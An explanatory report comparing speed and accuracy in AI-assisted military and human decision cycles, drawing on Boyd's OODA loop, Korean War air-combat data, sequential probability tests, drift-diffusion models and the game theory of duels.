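# Speed or accuracy: what gives the advantage when AI assists human decisions

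## Decision cycles and the dispute over what wins

A decision cycle is the repeated sequence in which a person or organisation gathers information, interprets it, chooses what to do, acts and looks at the result. Drivers, traders, managers and military staffs all work in such cycles. When two of them compete, each side's actions change the situation the other is trying to interpret, so the timing of a decision matters as well as its content. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of this work, especially sorting and interpreting information, and much of the military enthusiasm for it rests on the belief that whoever completes the cycle faster will win. Critics argue that the advantage goes to whoever understands the situation better, and that speed only amplifies the effects of good or bad understanding.

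Both camps take their vocabulary from John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force fighter pilot who retired as a colonel in 1975 and spent much of the rest of his life giving briefings on how people win and lose conflicts. He published very little, so the main record of his ideas is *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), an Air University Press edition of his slides, which are terse enough to support both camps' readings.

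### The OODA loop

Boyd divided the cycle into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act (OODA). A decision-maker observes what is happening, including the effects of their own last action, then orients by interpreting those observations through experience, culture and prior beliefs to form a picture of the situation. They decide on a response, which Boyd labelled a hypothesis, and act on it, which he labelled a test. They then observe the outcome, and the cycle repeats.

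A driver sees a ball roll into a residential street. She knows from experience that a child may run after it, so she chooses to brake rather than swerve, presses the pedal, and looks again. A driver with quicker reflexes who thinks only about the ball may steer round it and hit the child.

A battalion commander's drone, for example, shows three enemy tanks halted at the edge of a wood. After this observation, the commander has to orient by working out what the tanks are doing there. They could be preparing an attack, waiting for fuel, or drawing attention away from a river crossing a few kilometres off. The commander settles on one explanation and a response that fits it, perhaps artillery fire. The enemy's reaction to the first shells is evidence of whether the explanation was right.

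In Boyd's last drawing of the loop, from 1995, arrows labelled "implicit guidance and control" run from orientation directly back to observation and directly forward to action. They represent what experience makes automatic, such as where a practised driver looks and how she moves her foot before making a conscious choice. James Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, calls this version the "real" loop and the familiar ring of four arrows the "simple" one. The simple version spread through armies and business schools, and a fair amount of the dispute over Boyd is between people who have different diagrams in mind.

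### What "faster" and "more accurate" can mean

"Faster" can mean lower latency, the time from a signal to the response, or higher throughput, the number of decisions made in a given time. Suppose ten analysts each need an hour to examine an image, and an officer then needs two hours to approve a response. Hiring ten more analysts doubles the number of images examined per hour but leaves latency at three hours. Software that examines an image in a minute greatly raises throughput at that step, but the response still takes just over two hours, and more finished images wait for the officer.

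Claims about AI and speed often concern only one step of the decision cycle. *Will AI-Driven "Super-OODA Loops" Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025), a commentary by Michael Raska of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, gives the example of Ukrainian drone footage that AI processes in seconds and human operators would take hours to sift. This is a very large gain in the speed of observation. Raska adds that it often lets Ukrainian forces strike before Russian forces can respond, but that claim concerns the whole cycle, for which he gives no timings. Those timings matter because Boyd's theory concerns how quickly a force responds relative to its opponent, and a force can hit many targets a day while still responding slowly to enemy moves.

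"More accurate" is just as ambiguous. The label "tank" may be correct while the commander is wrong about why the tank is there. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, distinguishes recognising an image, which belongs to observation, from interpreting an object's function from its form, which belongs to orientation. A detection model's test score measures only the first, and a sharper camera will not correct errors in the second. In a contest, the accuracy that matters is accuracy of assessment, meaning how closely the judgement of the whole situation matches the facts at the moment of action.

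Decision-support systems, meaning software that gathers, ranks or interprets information or proposes actions for a person who decides, are used at different steps of the loop. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes the range. At the observe step, vision models pick out vehicles, aircraft and soldiers in sensor feeds, and language models go through intercepted messages and social media posts. At the orient step, software combines these streams into a single operational picture. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's data-fusion and targeting software, built by Palantir. At the decide step, systems generate, compare and rank courses of action, which are plan options that specify which forces do what, when and how. The act step is beyond decision support in the strict sense. For this step, the RSIS commentary lists networks and automated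 equipment that carry out a choice with little human input, such as electronic countermeasures against an incoming threat. The main point of *Stop Saying "AI"* is that an objection to one of these systems need not apply to another, which matters when assessing any claim that "AI" speeds up or corrupts "the loop".

### The case for the faster cycle

Boyd's most persuasive example came from the Korean War, in which he had flown. The US Air Force reported that its F-86 Sabres destroyed about ten Soviet-built MiG-15s for every Sabre lost. This puzzled Boyd because the MiG could climb and accelerate better, fly higher and, in much of its range, turn better. Robinson reconstructs Boyd's explanation in *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*. The Sabre's bubble canopy gave its pilot a wider view, so he observed and oriented sooner. Its hydraulic controls let him change manoeuvres quickly, so he could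 act on his decisions sooner. With each exchange the MiG pilot fell further behind, until he was reacting to a situation that had already changed.

Boyd called these quick changes of state "fast transients" and soon applied the idea to war in general. Slightly East of New's *Fast transients?* (2010) points out that he moved from dogfights to a theory of combat, "from engineering to strategy", between one chart and the next. In later slides he advised operating at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better, getting inside the adversary's loop, because an opponent who cannot form a mental picture that matches events will see ambiguity everywhere, grow confused, and over-react or under-react. Robinson quotes the historian Martin van Creveld's comparison with a chess player allowed only one move for every two by the opponent.

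The mechanism is plausible, but extra moves help only if they are decent, a condition people tend to leave out. A chess player who moves twice per turn and gives away a piece each time will lose quickly.

General Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, applied the argument to AI in a *60 Minutes* interview reported by Fox News. In the transcription by the trade site OODA Loop, he says that completing the loop faster than an opponent gives a decisive advantage "often times not always". His examples are Napoleon, who issued orders at two in the morning and had his marshals moving before the British woke up, and the German Blitzkrieg. He argued that AI belongs with these examples because it absorbs masses of complex information very rapidly. Milley's case also rested on seeing better, which is what the other camp emphasises. In remarks that Michigan Public (2023) published,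 he said that AI in theory lets a force "see the enemy and see yourself" as well as process information faster, and the 315th Airlift Wing, an Air Force Reserve unit, reported him making the same point with a line from Sun Tzu.

Officials and defence writers now call the goal "decision advantage". In its most useful sense, the term means being able to make better decisions than an opponent in time for them to matter, but usage varies. In its 2022 report on Joint All-Domain Command and Control, its plan to link sensors and commanders across all the services, the US Defense Department aims for a decision cycle that operates "faster relative to adversary abilities", in a passage that Johnson quotes. Johnson also found researchers writing in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, who expect AI to automate the loop in autonomous weapons and to replace human observation and judgement more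 broadly. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, gives a broader definition, in which the advantage depends on the interaction of true information, sound analysis, speed, fit with the context and timing. People who agree that AI should deliver decision advantage may therefore have very different systems in mind when deciding what to buy.

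### What the Korean War evidence can show

The Sabre's lopsided record is weak evidence for the speed thesis, because the record itself is doubtful and other factors may explain it.

Robinson wrote in a 2021 book that the OODA loop explained the 10:1 ratio, but he withdrew the claim after Michael Hankins, a curator at the National Air and Space Museum, told him the figure was almost certainly wrong. Hankins gave five or six to one as a reasonable number in Air & Space Magazine's *The F-86 Sabre, Hero of the Early Jet Age*. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *MiG Alley* still gives about eight to one. Robinson collected the other estimates in the table below from later histories.

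| Estimate | MiG-15s lost per F-86 lost |
|---|---|
| US Air Force, at the end of the war | 10 |
| Kenneth Werrell | 8.2 |
| National Museum of the U.S. Air Force | about 8 |
| Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson | 5.8 |
| Hankins, in Air & Space Magazine | 5 to 6 |
| Thomas McKelvey Cleaver | 1.1 to 1.5 |

The estimates differ largely because of how kills and losses were counted. According to the National Interest's *Cold War Battle in the Sky*, Dildy and Thompson's figure is based on 566 MiGs destroyed by Sabres and about a hundred Sabres lost in air combat, out of 224 lost altogether. The Russian historian Igor Seidov finds the number of non-combat losses suspiciously high. If MiGs had shot down all 224, which nobody claims, the ratio would be about 2.5 MiGs per Sabre. Cleaver adds that a Sabre that returned damaged and never flew again did not count as a combat loss, and that by 1952 the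 Air Force accepted gun-camera film as proof of a kill even when no one had seen the MiG go down.

The Sabres' kill ratio also varied with the pilots they faced. Dildy and Thompson put it at 1.4 to 1 against two elite Soviet divisions, the 303rd and the 324th, and at about 9 to 1 against all other Soviet, Chinese and North Korean pilots. The ratios differ by a factor of more than six, although the canopy was the same in both cases. Boyd thought the Americans' better training was insufficient to explain the result, but he was trying to explain a ratio of ten to one. *MIG Operations in Korea*, an Air War College paper by Taylor, accepts the old ratio but still attributes it partly to earlier combat experience and a good gunsight.

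The split does not isolate a single cause either. The opponents got worse after the elite divisions left in early 1952, but the Sabres also got quicker, because the later E and F models had more responsive hydraulic controls than the A model that had been more common before. Some of the improvement may therefore be Boyd's effect after all. Other causes are unrelated to decision cycles. Sabre pilots waited near Chinese airfields and shot MiGs as they took off or landed. By Seidov's account, two of the replacement Soviet divisions suffered almost half their losses between January and August 1952 during takeoff or landing. The MiG could also go into a spin at very high speed without any enemy action. Soviet pilots had orders not to cross the coast, so damaged Sabres escaped out to sea. And the MiGs' main task was to stop bombers, which they could often do while avoiding the Sabres.

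The Korean air war shows that aircraft performance on paper did not settle combat, and that the pilot mattered a great deal. It does not show that faster decision cycles made the difference, because Boyd inferred them from the design of the aircraft and from the result, without a separate measurement of how quickly pilots on either side decided. If anything, the difference in results by opponent favours the rival thesis, since Boyd treated previous experience as the main part of orientation, but this support is also weak because veterans shoot and fly better too.

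Boyd denied that the loop came from Korea. In a written comment on a critique from the early 1980s, he traced it to flight tests of the prototypes of the F-16 and its competitor. He kept the Sabre on his slides as an example, alongside the German defeat of France in 1940 and an Israeli raid of 1976. Boyd selected all three victories after the fact, so they can illustrate his theory but don't test it.

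### The case for orientation

Boyd offers the strongest support for the second position. On slides about command and control he called orientation the focal point and "the most important part of the OODA loop", because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. The slides begin with failures, including the evacuation of Saigon and Desert I, the abandoned 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Boyd complained that the institutional response was always more and better sensors, computers, displays and fusion centres. He wanted commanders and subordinates to share so much experience that they would read a situation alike with little talk. He also warned that variety and rapidity without harmony and initiative lead to confusion and chaos on one's own side. Speed still matters in Boyd's scheme, and the slides are full of advice to compress time, but a good shared orientation produces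 that speed.

According to Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, Boyd saw advantage "not in speed alone" but in shaping and disrupting the opponent's orientation. Raska compares each step of the loop across three stages: people working with their eyes and basic sensors, people assisted by AI as now, and a future in which AI systems do most of the cycle themselves. The orient step changes most, from one person's situational awareness, through machine-assisted fusion of data, to models that update themselves. Raska sees two dangers in this, circularity and deception. An expert he interviewed observed that forces point their sensors according to what they have already analysed, and analyse what they already believe they need to know, so a faster loop can keep relying on the same assumption. An enemy can also corrupt the system's interpretation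 by feeding it false data, and a force working at machine speed will act on that interpretation before anyone questions it. Raska calls the result a "digital fog of war", in which events reach people only through several AI systems of varying reliability. He argues this without measurements and concedes that the fully AI-driven loop is still largely theoretical. Three months earlier, in the RSIS commentary, he had been far more hopeful about the same loop.

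Johnson's objection would hold even if no one tampered with the data. He argues that observations mean little until someone places them in a context of history, culture, politics and intention. Machine learning relies on patterns in past data, and war is a poor source of them because opponents adapt, small causes can have very large effects, and the cases that matter most, such as nuclear crises, have hardly any precedents. People meet a new situation by guessing at the best explanation and revising the guess. Automating the decision loop to make it faster therefore sidelines the one step that copes with novelty. Johnson also does not think that confining AI to tactical tasks solves the problem. Tactical decisions have strategic effects, and the division between a machine that predicts and a human who judges erodes under stress, partly through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's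 advice without enough checking.

Johnson's description of the machines is dated. He wrote in 2022 about narrow algorithms trained on static datasets, good at *StarCraft* and simulated dogfights. Four years later, Wood and colleagues describe systems that developers can retrain as conditions change and that answer questions in plain language. It is no longer safe to assume that software cannot interpret a novel situation. The point about data holds up better. There are few real nuclear crises to learn from, and a better model does not change that, although human commanders have no more of them to learn from than the machines do.

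Other writers have attacked the loop itself. Johnson summarises critics such as James Hasik and Jim Storr, who find it too simple, too abstract, very hard to prove wrong, and of little use outside air combat, such as in insurgencies, civil wars or nuclear brinkmanship. Frans Osinga, the Dutch author of a long study of Boyd, replies that these critics miss how rich the idea is. Johnson sides with Osinga and treats the loop as an analogy for how commanders think and adapt, which Boyd never meant as a tested model. That defence may well be right, but an analogy is not evidence that the faster side wins.

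Daniels, writing for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-accredited body in Germany, asks what happens when planners apply the decision loop outside its original setting, in which two pilots in similar aircraft had the same aim and a handful of inputs. Talk of "outpacing" the enemy's loop assumes that the enemy reasons in the same way from similar information, but acting faster will not defeat an insurgent leader who is content to wait ten years. Timing also matters separately from speed, because a force can cycle so fast that its actions no longer relate to what the opponent is doing, when it would have done better to wait for the moment of greatest advantage. A campaign also contains many loops that run at different paces and depend on others. Compromised sensor data that causes a pilot to lose one engagement can, at higher levels, mislead every headquarters that relies on it,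 and pressure to act quickly makes the problem less likely to be caught.

The two camps agree more than their slogans suggest. Almost everyone values both speed and accuracy when neither requires giving up the other. They disagree about how much accuracy people lose by saving a given amount of time, and about whether AI changes that tradeoff or merely pushes people to accept less accuracy for more speed. Boyd's slides contain no numbers on either question.

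### A situation that moves while the cycle runs

An accurate picture of a situation can be out of date by the time anyone acts on it. Murray and colleagues build their National Defense University essay around this problem in cognitive warfare, the contest over what populations and institutions believe, where rumours and loyalties keep shifting. Suppose a staff measures opinion in a city, drafts a reply to a damaging rumour, gets it cleared and publishes it a week later. Even if the staff does every step competently, people may have stopped repeating the rumour by then. Acting at once on a single snapshot carries the same risk, because the situation may already have changed, while taking longer to follow events more carefully may mean acting too late to help. Murray and colleagues therefore add a third requirement to speed and quality, "temporal synchronization", which means that the organisation's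 understanding has to keep matching the situation until the action takes effect.

In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) describe organisations that sample their surroundings a few times early in the decision cycle and then work from those samples at human pace. They propose that machines observe, orient and act, sampling far more often, while people set the intent and limits and make the decisions. Command advantage would then come less from shortening individual cycles than from keeping the whole arrangement aligned with events. The proposal would give people more current information when they decide, but it does not try to speed up the decision itself.

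The essay is a proposal by three researchers writing in their own names. It reports no trial and gives no way to measure whether an organisation is "synchronized", so for now it only describes a goal. It also conflicts with the orientation camp. Murray and colleagues want to preserve human "situational interpretation", yet their design gives machines the orient step, which Johnson and Raska say people must not give up. Johnson cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a system that selects what a person sees, without disclosing what it left out, has power over that person's "cognitive intake". Under the proposed arrangement, an officer would have fresher information than any predecessor and full formal authority to decide, but would be choosing among interpretations that software had already made.

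## When to stop gathering evidence and act

During the Second World War, statisticians worked out how much accuracy a decision-maker loses by deciding sooner, in a much simpler case than a battle. The decision-maker has no opponent and must choose between two possibilities while informative but unreliable observations keep arriving. They can be surer if they wait longer, so they have to judge when to stop.

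### The sequential test

The Navy once compared two projectile designs by firing them in pairs, as the economist Milton Friedman recalls in a memoir excerpted in QuantEcon's online lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*. Garret Schuyler, a Navy captain, objected that completing the trial could be wasteful, because an experienced ordnance officer might see after a few hundred rounds that one design was clearly better. Friedman and his colleague Allen Wallis could not turn that instinct into a rule for when to stop, according to QuantEcon, so they took the problem to the mathematician Abraham Wald.

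Wald published a rule for when to stop, the sequential probability ratio test, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). After each observation, the observer calculates how much more likely that observation is under one of two hypotheses than under the other, and multiplies a running ratio by the result. They stop when the ratio passes an upper or lower limit.

The commander whose drone shows tanks at the edge of a wood must decide whether they are about to attack or waiting for fuel. Suppose that running engines are three times as likely if the tanks are about to attack, and silent engines are three times as likely if they are waiting. If the odds start even, each pass that finds engines running triples the odds of an attack, to 3 to 1, then 9 to 1, then 27 to 1, and each pass that finds them silent divides the odds by three. A commander who wants odds of at least 20 to 1 either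 way must wait until one kind of pass outnumbers the other by three, which takes three passes if they all agree and might take nine if they don't. The commander will be wrong about once in 28 decisions.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test. The proof assumes that the observer knows how likely each observation is under each possibility, and that the observations are independent. Three drone passes over the same decoy are not independent, so they count as closer to one observation than three.

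### Better evidence and lower thresholds

When observations arrive in a continuous stream, the sequential test becomes the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe quick choices. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) describes it for a person judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. A running total of evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the correct answer at an average rate A, while noise of size c moves it randomly. The person answers when the total reaches a threshold, at +z for one answer and −z for the other. Sometimes the noise carries the total to the wrong threshold first, and the person answers incorrectly.

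Two formulas follow:

- error rate = 1/(1 + exp(2Az/c²))
- mean decision time = (z/A) · tanh(Az/c²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so with a high threshold the decision time is roughly z/A, distance divided by speed. *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (Srivastava, Holmes and Simen, 2016) gives the same results in different notation. The table shows values calculated with the noise c set to 1.

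| Evidence rate A | Threshold z | Errors | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 26.9% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 1 | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8% | 1.93 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 11.9% | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.8% | 0.48 |

Doubling the evidence rate with the threshold at 1 cuts errors from 11.9% to 1.8% and the mean time from 0.76 to 0.48. Someone who wants the whole gain as speed can also halve the threshold. Errors then return to 11.9%, but the mean time falls to 0.19, a quarter of the original, because the evidence total covers half the distance at twice the speed. Doubling the quality of the evidence (the drift relative to the noise) therefore makes decisions four times as fast at equal accuracy.

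Lowering the threshold alone also saves time. With the original evidence, a threshold of about 0.45 reduces the mean time to the same 0.19, but errors rise to 29%. If a headquarters reports only that its decision times are shorter, readers therefore cannot tell whether the speed came from better evidence or a lower threshold.

More evidence of the same quality helps less than better evidence. If twice as many images arrive per minute, each as blurred as before, the noise accumulates faster along with the signal. At an error rate of 11.9%, the mean time then falls to 0.38, which is half the original time rather than a quarter. Even that reduction requires the extra images to be independent.

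Being free to stop early saves considerable time. With an evidence rate of 1, an observer who can stop at will needs an average of 0.76 time units to get errors down to 11.9%. An observer who must watch for a set period needs 1.39, by the formula that Bogacz and colleagues give for a fixed viewing time. Individual decision times vary widely around the 0.76 average, with a standard deviation of 0.58 by a formula from Srivastava and colleagues, so a staff that plans around the average will often still be undecided when that time is up.

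Their model also adds a fixed delay for perceiving the signal and moving a hand. Better evidence does not shorten that delay, just as faster image analysis does not shorten the two hours an officer takes to give approval.

### What an error costs

The formulas show how much time a given level of accuracy takes, but the right level depends on how harmful errors and delay are. Bogacz and colleagues describe one way to choose it, which is to add the penalty for the average delay to the penalty for an error multiplied by its probability, and pick the threshold that minimizes the sum. Only the ratio of the two penalties matters.

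With A and c both at 1, the best threshold is 1 if an error is as bad as 5.6 time units of delay. It rises to 2 at 31 units and to 3 at 208 units, where errors fall to about 0.25% and the mean time rises to 2.99. An error 37 times as bad therefore justifies waiting only about four times as long. In this model, a little more waiting prevents many errors as long as the evidence is sound, because raising the threshold by 1 adds roughly one unit of time and cuts errors about sevenfold.

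Irreversible acts need a higher threshold of evidence because later evidence cannot be used to correct them. If the commander sends a second drone to the wrong wood, it can fly back, and he has only wasted a flight. If he shells the wrong wood, he cannot undo it, whatever he learns afterwards. Delay can be irreversible too, as when the tanks really are about to attack, so the argument does not always favour waiting. Delay is even riskier when an opponent may act first, and theorists treat that case separately, as a duel.

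The two possible errors need not be equally harmful. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), Wald lets the investigator decide which risks are acceptable. Suppose the commander will accept shelling harmless tanks one time in a hundred and missing a real attack one time in twenty. By Wald's approximations, he should fire when the odds of an attack reach about 95 to 1, and stand down when the odds against one reach about 20 to 1.

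Nobody knows the losses from delay and error exactly, so it matters whether a mistaken threshold is too low or too high. In the example where the best threshold is 1, the combined loss is 1.43. It rises to 1.74 if the threshold is half a unit too low, but only to 1.62 if it is half a unit too high. In this case, someone unsure of the right threshold does better to set it slightly too high and gather more evidence before acting.

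Evidence of middling quality justifies the longest wait before acting. If the evidence carries no information, the best threshold is zero, because waiting takes time and reveals nothing. If the evidence is very clear, a brief look is enough. *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* makes the same point about experiments in which people try to give as many correct answers as they can in a fixed time. A headquarters that replaces a useless sensor with a mediocre one may therefore be right to decide more slowly than before.

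### When the situation can change

In everything so far, the right answer stays put while the observer thinks. Suppose instead that a missile launcher is either at a site or away from it, and that it switches between the two at random, at an average rate r. A reading that was right with probability q when someone took it, and is now T minutes old, is right about the present with probability

1/2 + (q − 1/2) · exp(−2rT)

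The reading is correct now if it was correct when taken and the launcher has since switched an even number of times, or if it was wrong when taken and the launcher has since switched an odd number of times. Adding the probabilities of these two cases gives the formula. As the reading ages, its advantage over a coin toss shrinks towards zero.

A quick reading that is 75% accurate and one minute old is a better guide than a careful one that is 95% accurate and ten minutes old only if the launcher switches more often than about once every 31 minutes. This example uses readings invented for this report, but it shows how strongly the better choice depends on the pace of events.

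| Average time between switches | Quick reading right now | Careful reading right now |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 70% | 56% |
| 31 minutes | 73% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 75% | 88% |
| 1 day | 75% | 94% |

The break-even point depends on the difference in age between the readings and on how much more accurate each is than chance. If the quick reading were only 55% accurate, the launcher would have to switch about every eight minutes for speed to be an advantage. So neither the faster side nor the more careful side always has the advantage, even without an opponent.

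An observer who has both readings should use both. At the break-even rate, each is 73% likely to be right on its own, and if they agree, their answer is about 87% likely to be right. The older reading is still useful evidence, though weaker than when it was new.

*Optimal models of decision-making in dynamic environments* (2018) gives the general rule for this discounting. Before adding each new reading, the observer weakens the old belief to allow for a possible switch since the last one. If the chance of a switch between readings is 10%, no record, however long and consistent, justifies odds better than 9 to 1 before the next reading. If there is no chance of a switch, the rule becomes the ordinary drift-diffusion model, in which old evidence keeps its full weight.

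When the correct answer can switch while an observer gathers evidence, there is a limit to how certain they can become by waiting. Veliz-Cuba, Kilpatrick and Josić (2015), in *Stochastic models of evidence accumulation in changing environments*, found that an ideal observer's belief levels off at a point that depends on how much information arrives during an average spell between switches. Suppose a spell brings enough evidence to raise the odds to nearly 500 million to 1 in a world that never changed. By their equations, the ideal observer's odds in the changing world would hover around 20 to 1. In their simulations, an observer who gave all evidence equal weight eventually became less accurate by watching longer, because each switch left more outdated evidence to outweigh. An observer can still wait for a rare run of very clear evidence before acting, but the wait grows steeply with the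 certainty they require.

Discounting old evidence correctly requires knowing how often the situation changes. According to *Analyzing dynamic decision-making models using Chapman-Kolmogorov equations* (2019), observers who expect too much change discard good evidence and are misled by noise, while those who expect too little rely too long on old evidence and notice changes late.

### Evidence that points the wrong way

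Requiring more evidence before acting reduces errors from noise, which averages out, but not errors from a source that is wrong in the same direction every time, such as a target list that still shows a unit at a base it has left. Bogacz and colleagues show that if the evidence points the wrong way in some fraction of cases, the error rate cannot fall below that fraction, however long the decision-maker waits.

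Suppose the source is wrong in this way in one case in ten, and the decision-maker does not know it. With A and c still at 1, the results are as follows.

| Threshold z | Mean decision time | Accuracy the decision-maker expects | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 88.1% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 1.93 | 98.2% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 2.99 | 99.8% | 89.8% |

When the source is faulty, gathering more data from it raises confidence but lowers accuracy. With the threshold at 1, noise pushes the total to the right answer 12% of the time, but with the threshold at 2 this happens less than 2% of the time. Averaged over all cases, raising the threshold from 2 to 3 takes another 1.06 time units and reduces error by only 1.2 percentage points. A separate check that caught and corrected half of the faulty records would reduce it by nearly five points.

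Verification is a check, made before acting, that the information behind a decision is correct and current. Outdated target data, the issue in the Minab strike during the 2026 US campaign against Iran, calls for verification rather than more time studying the same records. A faster machine reading those records would just reach the wrong decision sooner, with the same high confidence.

### How near people come to the best rule

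Most experiments on this question ask people to make hundreds of simple judgments, for example about moving dots, and to get as many right per minute as they can. *Of monkeys and men* reviews this work and reports that people often set the amount of evidence they require before answering near the most rewarding level, although some favoured accuracy over reward, especially before they knew the task well. *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making* (Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues, 2015) found near-optimal results when the evidence came through more than one sense.

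People were usually more cautious than was optimal. Evans, Bennett and Brown (2018), in *Optimal or not; depends on the task*, suspected that the design of the experiments was partly responsible. When the next question comes almost immediately, a wrong answer wastes little time, so the best strategy is to answer very hastily, perhaps more hastily than people can tolerate. They made people wait an extra 1.8 seconds after each error, which made a careful strategy more rewarding.

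Eighty students each made 1,200 judgements about the direction of a cloud of dots, and the analysis included 79 of the students. They began too cautious, but by the second half of the session their average threshold was close to optimal. Individuals differed widely, however. The statistical models classed 24 as too cautious, 24 as too hasty and 21 as optimal, and did not place the other 10 in any of these groups. A group's average can therefore be close to optimal even when most of its members are too cautious or too hasty, which matters if a single officer makes the decision.

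These students also learned within moments whether each answer was right. An officer approving strikes may not learn whether a decision was right until weeks later, if ever, and so can hardly use the outcomes to tune a threshold.

People do less well when the situation changes. In *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015) showed 48 people a series of stars and asked which of two triangles each star had come from. The source switched at a rate that varied between blocks of trials, and participants weren't told the rate. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate the rate they seemed to assume. For 47 of the 48, the assumed rate rose with the true one, but typically by only 40% as much. People overestimated slow rates of change and underestimated fast ones.

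The same thing happened in a second task, where 13 people watched dots that could reverse direction and reported the final direction. The reversals came every ten seconds on average in one session and twice a second in the other, but participants behaved as if they came about once every three seconds and once a second. When the motion was faint and the dots stopped less than 0.3 seconds after a reversal, median accuracy in the slow session was 7%, far below chance, because people expected stability and were still reporting the old direction. In the fast session it was 40%. When the dots kept moving for longer than 0.3 seconds after a reversal, accuracy was higher in the slow session, at 84% compared with 70% in the fast one.

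*Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal*, a larger study of a similar kind, compared its participants with the ideal observer and with two crude rules. No participant matched the ideal observer, but 77% did better than a rule that weighed all the evidence equally, and 88% did better than one that used only the latest item, even though neither rule had the noise that affects human judgement.

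People therefore have a reasonable sense of when old evidence has lost its value, but they adjust it too little as the pace of change varies. When conditions change faster than they are used to, they will tend to rely on old evidence for too long. In calm conditions, they will tend to discard evidence that is still good and react to noise, and a faster feed exposes them to more noise.

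## Acting before an opponent does

A lone observer can keep gathering evidence as long as it is worth the delay, but an opponent may act first. Theorists study this problem through games of timing, in which each player chooses when to act rather than what to do. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that served the US Air Force, did the first extensive work on these games between 1948 and 1952, according to *A Short Solution to the Many-Player Silent Duel with Arbitrary Consolation Prize* (Alpern and Howard, 2017).

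One of those researchers, the mathematician David Blackwell, described how the work began in an interview excerpted in the classroom activity sheet *David Blackwell and the Theory of Duels*. During a conversation at RAND, someone asked when two people should shoot if they are walking towards each other with one bullet each. If one misses, they have to keep walking, so the other can wait until a hit is certain. Blackwell recalled that the group worked out the theory in about a day.

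### The noisy duel

In the noisy duel, each player hears the other fire. Yanovskaya's entry *Duel* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives the usual scoring: +1 for hitting the opponent, −1 for being hit, and 0 if both or neither are hit. The players, Blue and Red, have accuracies p and q, their respective chances of hitting if they fire now. Both rise as the players approach each other, and reach 1 when they meet.

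If Blue fires first, it hits with probability p and gains 1. Otherwise it misses, Red walks up and cannot miss, and Blue loses 1. Blue's expected gain is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

If Red fires first, Blue loses 1 with probability q and wins otherwise, so Blue's expected gain is

(1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

Blue therefore does better by firing first when 2p − 1 is greater than 1 − 2q, which simplifies to p + q > 1. Red's gains are Blue's losses, so the same condition holds for Red. Each player would rather the other fired until the two accuracies add up to 1, and wants to fire first after that. If one player plans to wait past that point, the other has a reason to fire a moment sooner, so both end up firing when p + q = 1. *Games with a continuum of strategies*, a set of lecture notes from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, proves that both players should fire then and that Blue's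 expected gain is p − q.

A duelist with an even chance of hitting should sometimes wait. *Three Way Duels*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology (Ha, 2019), gives an example in which Alice has a 50% chance of hitting and Bob has a 30% chance. Alice should wait, because if Bob fires now, he misses 70% of the time and she then wins. Both should fire a little later, when their chances have risen to 60% and 40%.

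In a noisy duel, the size of the stakes does not affect when a player should fire. In *Nonantagonistic noisy duels of discrete type with an arbitrary number of actions* (Positselskaya, 2007), each side puts its own value on winning and on losing, yet the firing times still depend only on the two accuracies. Whoever fires first either wins or loses, so a player can only maximise the chance of winning. A more harmful error justified a longer wait for the lone observer, but a duellist who waits longer gives the opponent a better shot.

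### A head start compared with better aim

Let time t run from 0 to 1, with Red's accuracy equal to t except where the table gives something else.

| Case | Blue's accuracy | Red's accuracy | Both fire at | Chances of hitting then | Blue's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal players | t | t | 0.50 | 50% and 50% | 0 |
| Blue has a head start | t + 0.2 | t | 0.40 | 60% and 40% | 0.20 |
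| Blue is the better shot | √t | t | 0.38 | 62% and 38% | 0.24 |
| Head start, steeper curves | (t + 0.2)² | t² | 0.60 | 64% and 36% | 0.28 |
| Both twice as fast | 2t | 2t | 0.25 | 50% and 50% | 0 |

Each firing time is when the two accuracies sum to 1. With the head start, for example, t + 0.2 + t = 1 gives t = 0.4.

Blue's gain is its lead in accuracy when the players fire, whether that lead comes from starting earlier or aiming better. Speed helps here because it brings accuracy sooner. A head start of 0.2 helps Blue more in the fourth case than in the second because accuracy is rising faster when the players fire, and it would not help at all if accuracy had stopped rising. When both sides speed up equally, they fire sooner and neither gains.

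The right moment to fire is when p + q = 1. Blue's expected gain is then the same whether Blue or Red fires first, so firing faster gives no advantage. It helps only against an opponent who has waited past that moment.

Blue can also waste its head start by firing too early or planning to fire too late. If it fires at t = 0.2, its accuracy is only 40%, and it expects to lose 0.2 instead of gaining 0.2. If it plans to wait until t = 0.6, Red can fire just before then with nearly 60% accuracy, and Blue again expects to lose about 0.2.

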